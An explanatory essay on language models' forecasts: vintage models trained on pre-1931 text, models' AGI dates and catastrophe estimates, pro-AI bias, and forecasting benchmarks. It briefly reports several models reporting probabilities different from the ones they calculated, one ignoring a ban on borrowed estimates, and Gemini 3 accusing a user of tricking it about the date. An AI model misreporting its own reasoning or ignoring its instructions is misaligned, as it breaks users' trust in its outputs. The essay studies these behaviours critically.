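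A model might also react to the year 2030 for some unrelated reason, such as its place in science fiction. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the ban to August 2025, close to the models' release dates, and compared forecast dates out to 2035. The differences were mostly much smaller, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. Sensitivity to the date therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not most.

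Both studies are relevant to the character reading, the view that a forecast belongs to a role the model plays. A model can play an economist in 2005 well enough to avoid mentioning the crash. But the role's forecasts come from a model trained on text about the crash, and they differ from those of someone who hasn't read about it.

### A model that wouldn't accept the date

Models can also err in the other direction, by rejecting dates later than their training data. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet access at first. It refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of tricking it, then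 apologized once it could look up the date. A writer who used the model to edit articles about recent events saw something similar. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes a summary of the model's reasoning that treats 2025 as a "purely fictional scenario".

A mistake about the current date could spoil a forecast even if the model knows the subject well. If someone asks in mid-November 2025 whether a law will pass by the end of 2025, a model that assumes it is still 2024 may forecast as if the law had a year or more to pass, when it has only six weeks.

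### Talkie, a model from 1930

A vintage model is trained only on text from before a date in the distant past, so it doesn't have to be told to ignore later events. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released one called talkie in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright had expired on works up to then.

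Talkie's developers measured how well the model anticipates the future by calculating its surprisal on event descriptions from *The New York Times*. *Introducing talkie* reports that surprisal rises after the cutoff, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This curve could mean that events become harder for the model to predict the further they are from the cutoff, with the world of 1935 still fairly predictable from 1930 but the world of 1965 not predictable at all.

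A second vintage model gives reason to doubt that reading. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They then measured the surprisal of TypewriterLM, talkie and the modern Llama 3.1 8B on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The table gives the averages in bits per byte, using the base versions of the two vintage models.

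| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

Llama's surprisal stays roughly flat across the decades up to its cutoff, so descriptions of recent events aren't harder to predict for a model that has read about them. After 2023 its surprisal rises by as large a proportion as talkie's, though this is based on only 38 events. This suggests that much of the rise is due to memory. A model that has read about a battle can easily predict a description of it, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the battle. Unfamiliar names such as "Sputnik" will also add to the rise.

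The size of the rise also makes it hard to interpret as a forecast. For a description of 60 characters, talkie's extra 0.467 bits per byte add up to 28 bits, which lowers the description's probability by a factor of about 270 million, and events after 1930 were not 270 million times less likely than those before. The plateau may occur because, by the 1960s, talkie can anticipate little in a description except ordinary grammar and common words, which don't become harder to predict with time.

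Talkie also has a chat version, and The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reproduces conversations with it. The model describes the Europe of 2026 as a continent of a billion people crossed by iron railroads, with steamships that travel between London and New York in ten days. It doesn't predict a second world war, on the grounds that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but it adds a lengthy qualification about "smouldering animosities" in Europe and possible trouble between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia.

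### Leaks in old text

A model meant to be trained only on old text can also pick up later information. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, first elected in 1932, and listed several New Deal laws. *Introducing talkie* attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another, but Luo and colleagues also got an answer about the New Deal from the larger model's chat version. The larger model also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

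Library catalogs misdate some books, and later editions add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Talkie's developers filtered out documents with telltale modern phrases, but some got through. Modern AI transcription also tends to insert modern facts when it converts scanned pages into text, so the developers used older software, whose output is full of errors. In their experiments, training on this text achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%.

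TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to November 1918, five years after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a likely source, *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. Their filter dated each serial by its first year, so every later volume passed.

To measure how common such leaks are, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events and counted the answers that added something correct to what the question had already said. Talkie's chat version did this for 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, or about nine of them, and a chat version of TypewriterLM did it for 0.6%, or about seven. These rates are low partly because the models recall facts poorly. Even on events before their cutoffs, which they should be able to recall, talkie added something correct only 53% of the time and TypewriterLM 20%, so better vintage models may well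 leak more.

Because of the leaks, talkie contains some facts about the Second World War, which makes its answer that no such war was coming stranger. Whatever produced that answer evidently didn't draw on everything the model had stored.

### Modern help with the chat version

Talkie's developers wanted to turn it into a conversation partner without teaching it to sound like a modern assistant. They began with question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies during a further round of training, which raised talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The developers acknowledge that this influenced talkie's behavior in anachronistic ways, and after the training, the smaller version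 spoke in listicles.

So the answers about 2026 and the next war come from a model that a 2026 assistant helped to train. Claude judged how well talkie followed instructions, which may not have changed what talkie says about Italy and Yugoslavia. But modern assistants also tend to give careful answers that name risks on both sides, so the hedging could have come from the old text or from Claude's judging. Giving the base model the same questions, written as the opening of a 1930 article, would help to settle which.

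Luo and colleagues limited modern influence more strictly. Every answer in their chat training uses only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people then checked them for modern knowledge.

### Whose expectations are they?

Researchers disagree about what a vintage model can represent. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) proposes using such models to study the minds of people alive today. Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that they model the surviving archive rather than simulate past minds or populations. That archive depends on who could write, what got printed and what libraries kept. He says claims about public discourse need more support than claims about texts, and claims about whole populations need more still.

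*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 866 questions drawn from 187 texts of 1831–1930, gives some idea of how well talkie represents even the texts. It first measured the probability each model assigned to authentic answers compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model did best of the seven scored this way. It picked the authentic answer in 39.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same design trained on modern text.

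When the models had to write their own answers, the order reversed. On tasks such as writing a passage that could have appeared in a given magazine in a given year, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and talkie's chat version scored 32.9, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the requested date more closely, with an average error of about 4 years compared with talkie's 13. But GPT-6 Astra has read about what happened after that date, so its convincing imitation of a writer from 1910 is no evidence of what people in 1910 expected. The studies of pretended cutoffs suggest that this later knowledge would affect its forecasts too. Talkie's probabilities are more useful for learning what people expected than either model's prose.

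Talkie's answers are also hard to assign to any one group of writers. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking 100 separate instances of the model, before its release, what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. The model sometimes named Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. When Breen asked 70 instances about themselves, nearly all said they were men, a surprising number said they lived in London, and typical professions were physician, journalist and gentleman. He attributes part of this to the chat training, because its etiquette books shift the model's answers toward Victorian polite society, even though the base model has ample information about the 1920s.

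The forecast for 2026 is consistent with this. By 1930 the fastest liners were crossing the Atlantic in about five days, so a ten-day crossing would have been a poor prediction for someone living then and sounds more like one from 1860. If the answer mixes the hopes of several generations, it may be a forecast that no one ever made.

That doesn't make it talkie's own forecast in any strong sense. The model could simply have copied the remark about the madness of 1914–1918 from any number of editorials. Surprisal is harder to explain as copying, because talkie gives a probability to a description of the moon landing, which no one before 1931 could have reported. The model must be generalizing from its text, so it has expectations at least in the weak sense that any statistical model does. Expectations in a stronger sense would require some stability, and Breen's experiment suggests that talkie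 lacks it. For an instance that places itself in 1930, the year 2026 is 96 years away, but for one that places itself in 1860, it is 166 years away. The Decoder shows only one answer about a second world war, and it would take another hundred to tell whether talkie usually expects peace.

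## What models say about the future of AI

A model's training text contains many human opinions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, will arrive, and about whether it would be a catastrophe. The actual arrival date can't have leaked into that text, because it is still in the future.

### Sixteen models in 2024

*AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 models for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The prompt listed three conditions for counting AGI as achieved: an AI wins a journalism prize under a human pen name, another discovers an unexpected cancer treatment with colleagues who don't know it is an AI, and a third runs a multinational company for a year at record profit. The prompt also supplied a base rate of 1% and asked for an estimate based on a mathematical or statistical model.

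The answers ranged from 3% for Reka-Core to 47.6%, and 13 of the 16 were 15% or lower. The paper's abstract gives 47.6% as GPT-4o's answer and 12.5% as the median, but its results table lists 47.6% for pplx-70b-online and 45% for GPT-4o, with a median of 12.25%.

Ten of the models described their method as Bayesian, and most of those started from the 1% base rate. In Bayesian updating, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI is coming than if it isn't. Starting from 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, a model needs a multiplier of about 3 to reach 3% and about 90 to reach 47.6%. Each model had to choose its own multiplier, and those choices account for almost all of the difference between their answers. Davide and colleagues didn't run the prompt without the base rate, so it's unknown how much the 1% lowered the answers.

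The models then rated all 16 forecasts, including their own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as the clarity of the rationale and the choice of statistical model. The average score was 4.2. Pplx-70b-online came first and Gemini 1.5 Pro last. The raters agreed well overall, although some ranked Pplx-70b-online below tenth. The criteria don't cover whether the probability is right, which nobody can check until the end of 2030, so the ratings mostly measure how well each model wrote up its forecast.

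Davide and colleagues also point out that the median is close to the result of a 2023 survey, in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. The match is weaker than it sounds because the median is for 2030, three years later. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between their two estimates gives about 16% for 2030. Their question was also worded differently and included no base rate, and Davide and colleagues concede that comparing the two performances would be inappropriate.

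### Dates from older and newer models

Those 16 models are now several generations old. There seems to be no published study that asks successive generations the same question about when AGI will arrive, with repeated runs for each model. The closest substitute is Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll*, a company web page where 50 models each answer the same question once. The poll defines AGI strictly, as a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against a hostile examiner, match professionals in every field, and program and do physical work at a human level. The table gives the midpoints of some of the forecasts.

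| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 2075, GPT-4 2040–2050, GPT-4o 2045–2055 | GPT-5.2 2033, GPT-5.3 Codex 2042, GPT-5.4 2038 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku 2060 | Claude Sonnet 4 2034, Claude Haiku 4.5 2040 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2042, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2049 | Gemini 3 Flash 2032, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2032 |
| xAI | Grok 3 2045 | Grok 4 2035, Grok 4.20 2031–2032 |
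| DeepSeek | V3 2040 | V3.2 2042–2043 |

Newer models mostly give earlier dates, but each date comes from a single run, so the dates can only illustrate the pattern. Opper lists "Claude Opus 4" four times, with dates from 2032 to 2037. If those are four runs of one model, chance alone can move a date by five years. If they are different models under one label, the list can't be used to compare them. A model's size may matter as much as its age, since the smaller of two Qwen 3 models gave 2055 and the larger gave 2035.

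GPT-4o appears in both sources, and its answers are hard to reconcile. It gave AGI a 45% chance by late 2030 in one and a central date of 2045–2055 in the other. If the central date is a median, the two answers together imply only about a 5% chance that AGI arrives in the two decades in between. The stricter definition probably explains some of the discrepancy, since many models in the poll named robotics as the main obstacle.

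Some of the newer models also reasoned as if it were still an earlier year. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, described GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as current frontier models, though both date from 2024 or earlier. If it reached 2032 by adding eight years to 2024, the same reasoning starting from 2026 would have given 2034.

The list of permitted answers also affects what models say. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models had to pick a year from 2027 to 2034. Five chose 2029 and one chose 2030. A similar question in another edition replaced the years after 2030 with the option "Later than 2030", and three of six models chose it. The models in these debates respond to each other's arguments, so their votes are not independent forecasts.

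Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes models' predictions of how future AI systems will score on several tests. The predictions were nearly identical for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but varied much more for Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions. The paper interprets this as a sign that models treat the second test as more open-ended. A simpler explanation is that the predictions for GPQA Diamond were already near the maximum score, which left little room for them to differ.

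### The probability of catastrophe

The evidence on catastrophe is much better. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) questioned 241 models from 33 developers on November 6, 2026. Each model estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording taken from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each also gave a 90% interval and chose the most likely cause from a list of four. Kauk ran every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, for about $35 in total.

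The models' median answer was 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question varied much more. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23.0 points, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Averaging five runs makes the models look slightly more alike than they are, but based on Kauk's reliability figures, the standard deviation for single answers would still be only about 6 points. Of the 241 models, 221 usually named loss of control over AI as the cause.

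Kauk thinks the answers probably echo human writing, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. The narrow spread fits this, because if every model gives something like an average of human opinion, their answers will differ far less than people's opinions do. But the models weren't simply repeating the survey's median for this question, since their median is twice as high.

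Newer models did not give clearly higher probabilities. With price and other characteristics held constant, each later year of release multiplied the odds by 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.22. At those limits, if one model gave 10%, a comparable model released two years later would give 8.6% or 14%, so a moderate rise is still possible. The comparison also includes few early models, because only about 2% of those tested came out before June 2024 and half came out in or after March 2026. Newer models did agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points in the newer half and 5.5 in the older half.

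### The same models under other instructions

Kauk used one prompt throughout, and other prompts produce very different numbers. Another edition of Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll* asks about catastrophic and suffering risks as well as existential ones, and tells the models to reason for themselves instead of "parroting" someone's estimate. A further edition tells them to build a mathematical model from their own inputs and report whatever it produces. These six models answered both, again in single runs.

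| Model | Own reasoning | Own mathematical model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10–20% | 64% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12% | 24% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 12% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 35% | 17% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 35% | 7% |

Repeated answers to Kauk's question typically varied by about 4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 48-point jump. A more likely explanation is how Claude calculated its answer. It multiplied guessed probabilities along each of three routes to disaster and added the results, 0.404 + 0.080 + 0.143 = 0.627. The largest term depends on Claude's guess that developers have a 20% chance of aligning a dominant AI system with human values. Raising that guess to 50% would bring the total below 50%.

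 GPT-5.5 pro reported only 1%, and it got there by a mistake in arithmetic. Its formula was

P = 1 − exp(−h × a × c × (e^(rT) − 1)/r)

where h = 0.001 is the starting danger per year, a = 0.05 is the chance that alignment fails, c = 0.20 is the chance that a failure is catastrophic, and r = 0.30 is the yearly growth of computing power over T = 30 years. The model put the quantity inside the exponential at 0.01. Its own inputs give 0.27, and a probability of about 24%.

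Other models reported different numbers from the ones they calculated. Kimi K2.5 Fast calculated 58% and reported 27%, although the prompt forbade adjustments. Trinity calculated 10.6% and reported 7%, while Grok 4 calculated 7.8% and reported 12%. Something besides the equations evidently influenced their answers. GPT-5 also broke the earlier poll's ban on borrowed estimates, supporting its 30% with a survey of AI safety leaders whose median estimate was 25%.

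Estimates depend on how catastrophe is defined, even within one answer. Kimi K2.7 Code gave 10% for existential catastrophe and 20–40% for a broader class of disasters. When Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* offered ranges to choose from, Claude Opus 4.6 picked 26–50%, well above the 15% it gave in its own words. In another edition of Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, limited to AI ending humanity, Gemini 3.1 Pro voted for 10% and defended it partly as "the strongest consensus position among the models here".

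### Do more capable models see more risk?

In March 2024 a forum user tested whether smarter models play down the danger from superintelligent AI, which might be a sign of self-interest. The user's post, *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, reports the opposite. GPT-4 acknowledged more risk than ChatGPT 3.5, and Claude Sonnet acknowledged more than either.

One person's conversations can't establish this, because any difference between the models could have come from the way each conversation went. The post compares three models but gives a probability only for Claude. The user asked Claude about harm to humanity if people make no radical changes to their priorities, and Claude based its answer on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, and others in the field. When the user opened a new session with the published excerpt, Claude wouldn't give a number.

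Kauk found a modest version of the same pattern under controlled conditions. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. More expensive models tend to be more capable, though price also reflects size and what a developer thinks it can charge.

### Overrating AI in the present

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether 11 models overrate AI. It used their advice and their estimates of existing quantities, not forecasts, so it does not show whether models that overrate AI also forecast early AGI, as one might expect them to.

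They first asked models for ranked lists of five things to study, invest in, work at or found a company around. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and its average rank in those lists was 1.23. Because nobody knows how often AI should appear, they call this result "prominence" and use "bias" only for their other two experiments.

In the second experiment, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 US jobs, half of them in AI and matched to the other half by occupation, state and industry. They overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the recorded pay for the matched jobs differed by 2.7%. The records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for a type of job in an area, so they may leave out some of the extra that employers pay for AI skills.

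The third experiment avoids that problem by using counts of degrees and other credentials. The models overestimated the numbers awarded by AI programs about 28% more than those for similar computing programs. All 11 models leaned toward AI in both the salary and the credential experiments, which makes a general tilt quite believable. It is an open question whether the models with the strongest tilt also expect AGI soonest.

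### Why newer models might answer differently

Newer training text is the most plausible reason that models now give earlier dates for AGI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), human forecasts have moved from mid-century toward the near term over five years, and prediction markets now center on the 2030s. The median in one large survey moved 13 years closer in one year. The models' dates have shifted in the same direction by a similar amount. Sonar Pro, which searches the web, borrowed its answer of 2033 directly from a Metaculus forecast of August 2033, which it cited.

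Three OpenAI models released close together gave dates of 2033, 2042 and 2038. Training text can't easily explain these differences, which could be noise or the result of post-training. Newer models also agree more closely about catastrophe, which might be due to shared training methods or shared text. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from training to see whether the stated risks persist, which would help separate these two explanations.

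Better reasoning is a less well supported explanation. When Kauk raised a given model's reasoning setting, its estimate of the chance of catastrophe barely moved. Only the upper end of its interval rose, by 2.7 percentage points at the maximum setting. More capable models may still reason better at any setting, but they may also just remember more of what people have written about the risk.

Differences in wording can look like differences between model generations. The 2024 study and the later polls used different definitions, and GPT-4o's two answers show how much the definition can change a single model's answer. Kauk kept the wording fixed for catastrophe, and there is so far no clear rise or fall across generations.

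## How forecasting accuracy has changed across model generations

Nobody can score a model's predicted date for AGI yet, but thousands of shorter-range forecasts have resolved, and they show that accuracy has improved greatly since 2023. In two long-running contests, the best AI systems have become about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Models given only the question, without search or other help, are much less accurate.

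### How ForecastBench works

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced *ForecastBench*, a benchmark consisting only of questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are made, so a leaked outcome can't help. They also collected forecasts on 200 of the questions from the general public and from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the benchmark as of October 2025. A new round of 500 questions comes out every two weeks. Software writes half of them from regularly updated data (for example, whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year). The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030).

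Since forecasters take part in different rounds, raw Brier scores would favor whoever got the easy questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. In Murphy's notation, the adjusted score for question i is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)² − γᵢ + γ̄

where γᵢ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is an average difficulty. For a market question, γᵢ is the squared error of the market's own price. Suppose γ̄ is 0.08. A forecaster who scores 0.16 on a question where the market scored 0.20 ends up with 0.04. Another who scores 0.04 where the market scored 0.01 ends up with 0.11, which is worse.

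### From a modest gap to probable parity

In October 2025 the best model on the leaderboard was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101 (lower is better). Superforecasters scored 0.081, and GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

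However, this leaderboard's prompts for market questions include a recent market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. On market questions, which make up half of the benchmark, GPT-4.5's score, the best of 2025, therefore mostly measured the traders' accuracy.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute could no longer statistically distinguish the superforecasters' performance from that of the top system, made by Cassi AI. The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute adds that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison is a statistical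 extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It also considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, published a reply. *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, require little human judgment because sports databases cover them. It also objects that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices.

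*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, partly addresses the second objection. ForecastBench now reports a version of the index that Murphy used, 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score), on which always answering 0.5 earns about 50. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who repeated the price given in the prompt would score 70.93 on market questions. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, which suggests that both added something beyond the price.

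Dominus also tested 527 entries individually against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price the forecasters were shown. The post describes it as the price they were shown, so the test is harder than that description implies.

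The index is also poorly suited to comparing scores from different dates. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowers everyone's index under the formula.

### Bots against professionals

FutureEval is a series of tournaments on Metaculus in which bots, programs built around language models, compete with one another and with professional forecasters. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 round, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck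 on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

When the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 and the professionals gave it 0.7, the bots score −15.4. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. If every question were of this kind, an average score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

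*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of averages. The intervals up to spring 2026 come from the earlier analysis, and the last one follows from the published p-value.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
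| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first four tournaments show no sign of progress, though developers released better models throughout that year. The intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have been 15 points in all four. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be due to chance, but the further change from spring to summer could be (p = 0.784).

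In summer 2026 the gap between the professionals and the bots was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in 93.5% of such tournaments. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The standard error was about 3.2 points, so either team could really be 6 points better. The result does rule out a gap like that of mid-2025.

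A non-significant gap can be weak evidence of parity. In late 2024 the professionals' 8.9-point lead wasn't significant either, but nobody took it for parity, and they won clearly in the tournaments just before and just after. The case for parity in 2026 depends on the narrower intervals around a gap near zero, because the p-value alone would not be enough. The same caution applies to ForecastBench's p-value of 0.41 for Cassi against the superforecasters.

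Individual professionals still tend to forecast better than individual bots. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

### How much comes from the model

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tested models that were given only a Polymarket question. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always giving the base rate would have scored 0.216. Newer versions were no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was level with Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009, a significant difference. The lack of improvement is all the more surprising because the newer models' training text runs later, to January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, and may have included some of the outcomes.

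These versions came out only a few months apart, but bare models improve over longer periods. As of October 2025, the best scores on ForecastBench's market questions without the market price in the prompt were improving by 0.036 a year.

Metaculus compares models more fairly by running 65 bots that share a prompt, and most use the same news search. In spring 2026 GPT-5.1 came first among them, but the older o3 came fourth, almost level with GPT-5.2. Allowing a model more reasoning helped in all eight pairs that Wilson compared. But these simple bots are falling behind the field. The best of them came second of 96 in mid-2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Much of the recent progress must therefore come from the more elaborate programs that others have built around the models.

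Those programs still need a good underlying model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good program helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but can't bring a weak model up to the frontier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized forecasting systems.

### Forecasts from old training text

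A model's forecasts get worse over time even though the model stays the same. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) measured this in *Are LLMs Prescient?* with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that a language model writes from each day's news. They used 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, covering January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions.

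Part of this decline reflects memory rather than forecasting ability, because the models could have read about the events in the early questions during training. But the decline continues past the training cutoff, and it persisted when Dai and colleagues gave the models recent news articles to consult. An old model seems to lack more than the latest facts, and may also lack the background needed to judge which of them matter.

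Some of the questions test recall rather than forecasting, whatever their date. One asks how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, "as reported by February 2024", but astronomers had worked out the answer long before. Questions like this also get harder for a model whose training text ends early.

The decline makes model generations harder to compare. If a 2026 model beats a 2024 model on questions about this autumn, the newer model may reason better, or it may just have been trained on two more years of news.

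### Training on questions that have resolved

Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. In a 2025 project, Turtel and colleagues trained a model on Polymarket questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* mentions the project among work that has narrowed the gap to superforecasters without closing it. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July 2026, combines models it has trained with commercial ones.

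A common training method is reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. Developers collect questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, so that it can't have memorized the outcomes. They can add news articles from before each question's forecast date to give the model information to reason from. The model then answers each question several times, writing out its reasoning. Software scores each answer against the outcome and compares the score with the average for that question. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text of better answers more probable and the text of worse ones less probable. After many rounds, the developers test the model on questions that resolved later than any in training.

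Suppose the event happened and the model's four answers were 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If the reward is minus the squared error, the rewards are −0.49, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.235. The rewards for 0.6 and 0.8 are above the average, so training makes those answers, and the reasoning that came before them, more likely.

Training on a single question about an event that happened pushes the model's forecast toward 1. Over many questions, the pushes toward 0 and 1 balance out, because the Brier score on average rewards forecasts that match the true frequency. The model needs many questions to learn that frequency, because the training data records only whether each event happened, as a 0 or 1.

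The reward does not depend on how the model arrived at its probability. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved to no. On a training set like that, both a habit of giving low probabilities, like PaLM 2's, and an understanding of the events would earn a reward.

### Whose forecast is it?

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's forecasting system how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system divided the research among several agents, cited 212 sources, and answered 7%. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way.

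Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two other systems, as they were in early 2026, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI's system gave its model search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi's system broke the question into smaller ones, searched for news on each, and had o3 and GPT-5 make forecasts. Another model then read their reasoning and produced a single forecast. If that forecast was far from the market price, a model reviewed it and could change it. This review step improved the score by almost 0.01.

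Cassi's forecast thus combines the work of more than one model, the journalists whose articles the search found, traders, and the engineers who chose the steps, so it seems best to call it the system's forecast. If anything in the system believes the forecast, it is most likely the model that writes the final number after reading the rest, much as a committee's chair can come to believe the committee's estimate. xAI's system has no model in that role. It averages eight runs, and the result may be a number that none of them gave.

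The superforecasters' entry on ForecastBench is also an aggregate. It is the median of forecasts from 39 people, and it might not match what any one of them thought. Each of the 39 had a view before their forecasts were combined, but the accuracy of a whole system doesn't show whether a single run of a model has one.

### From accuracy to belief

One could argue that if a model accurately forecasts events that hadn't happened when it was trained, it must contain something that tracks how the world works, and that this something is a set of beliefs.

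The first part of this is sound. The model could still be copying other people's forecasts, as GPT-4.5 did with the market prices, but copying doesn't explain all of the recent results. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than the consensus on busy prediction markets, yet combining the two was more accurate than using the consensus alone, which wouldn't have happened if the system had only repeated the market price.

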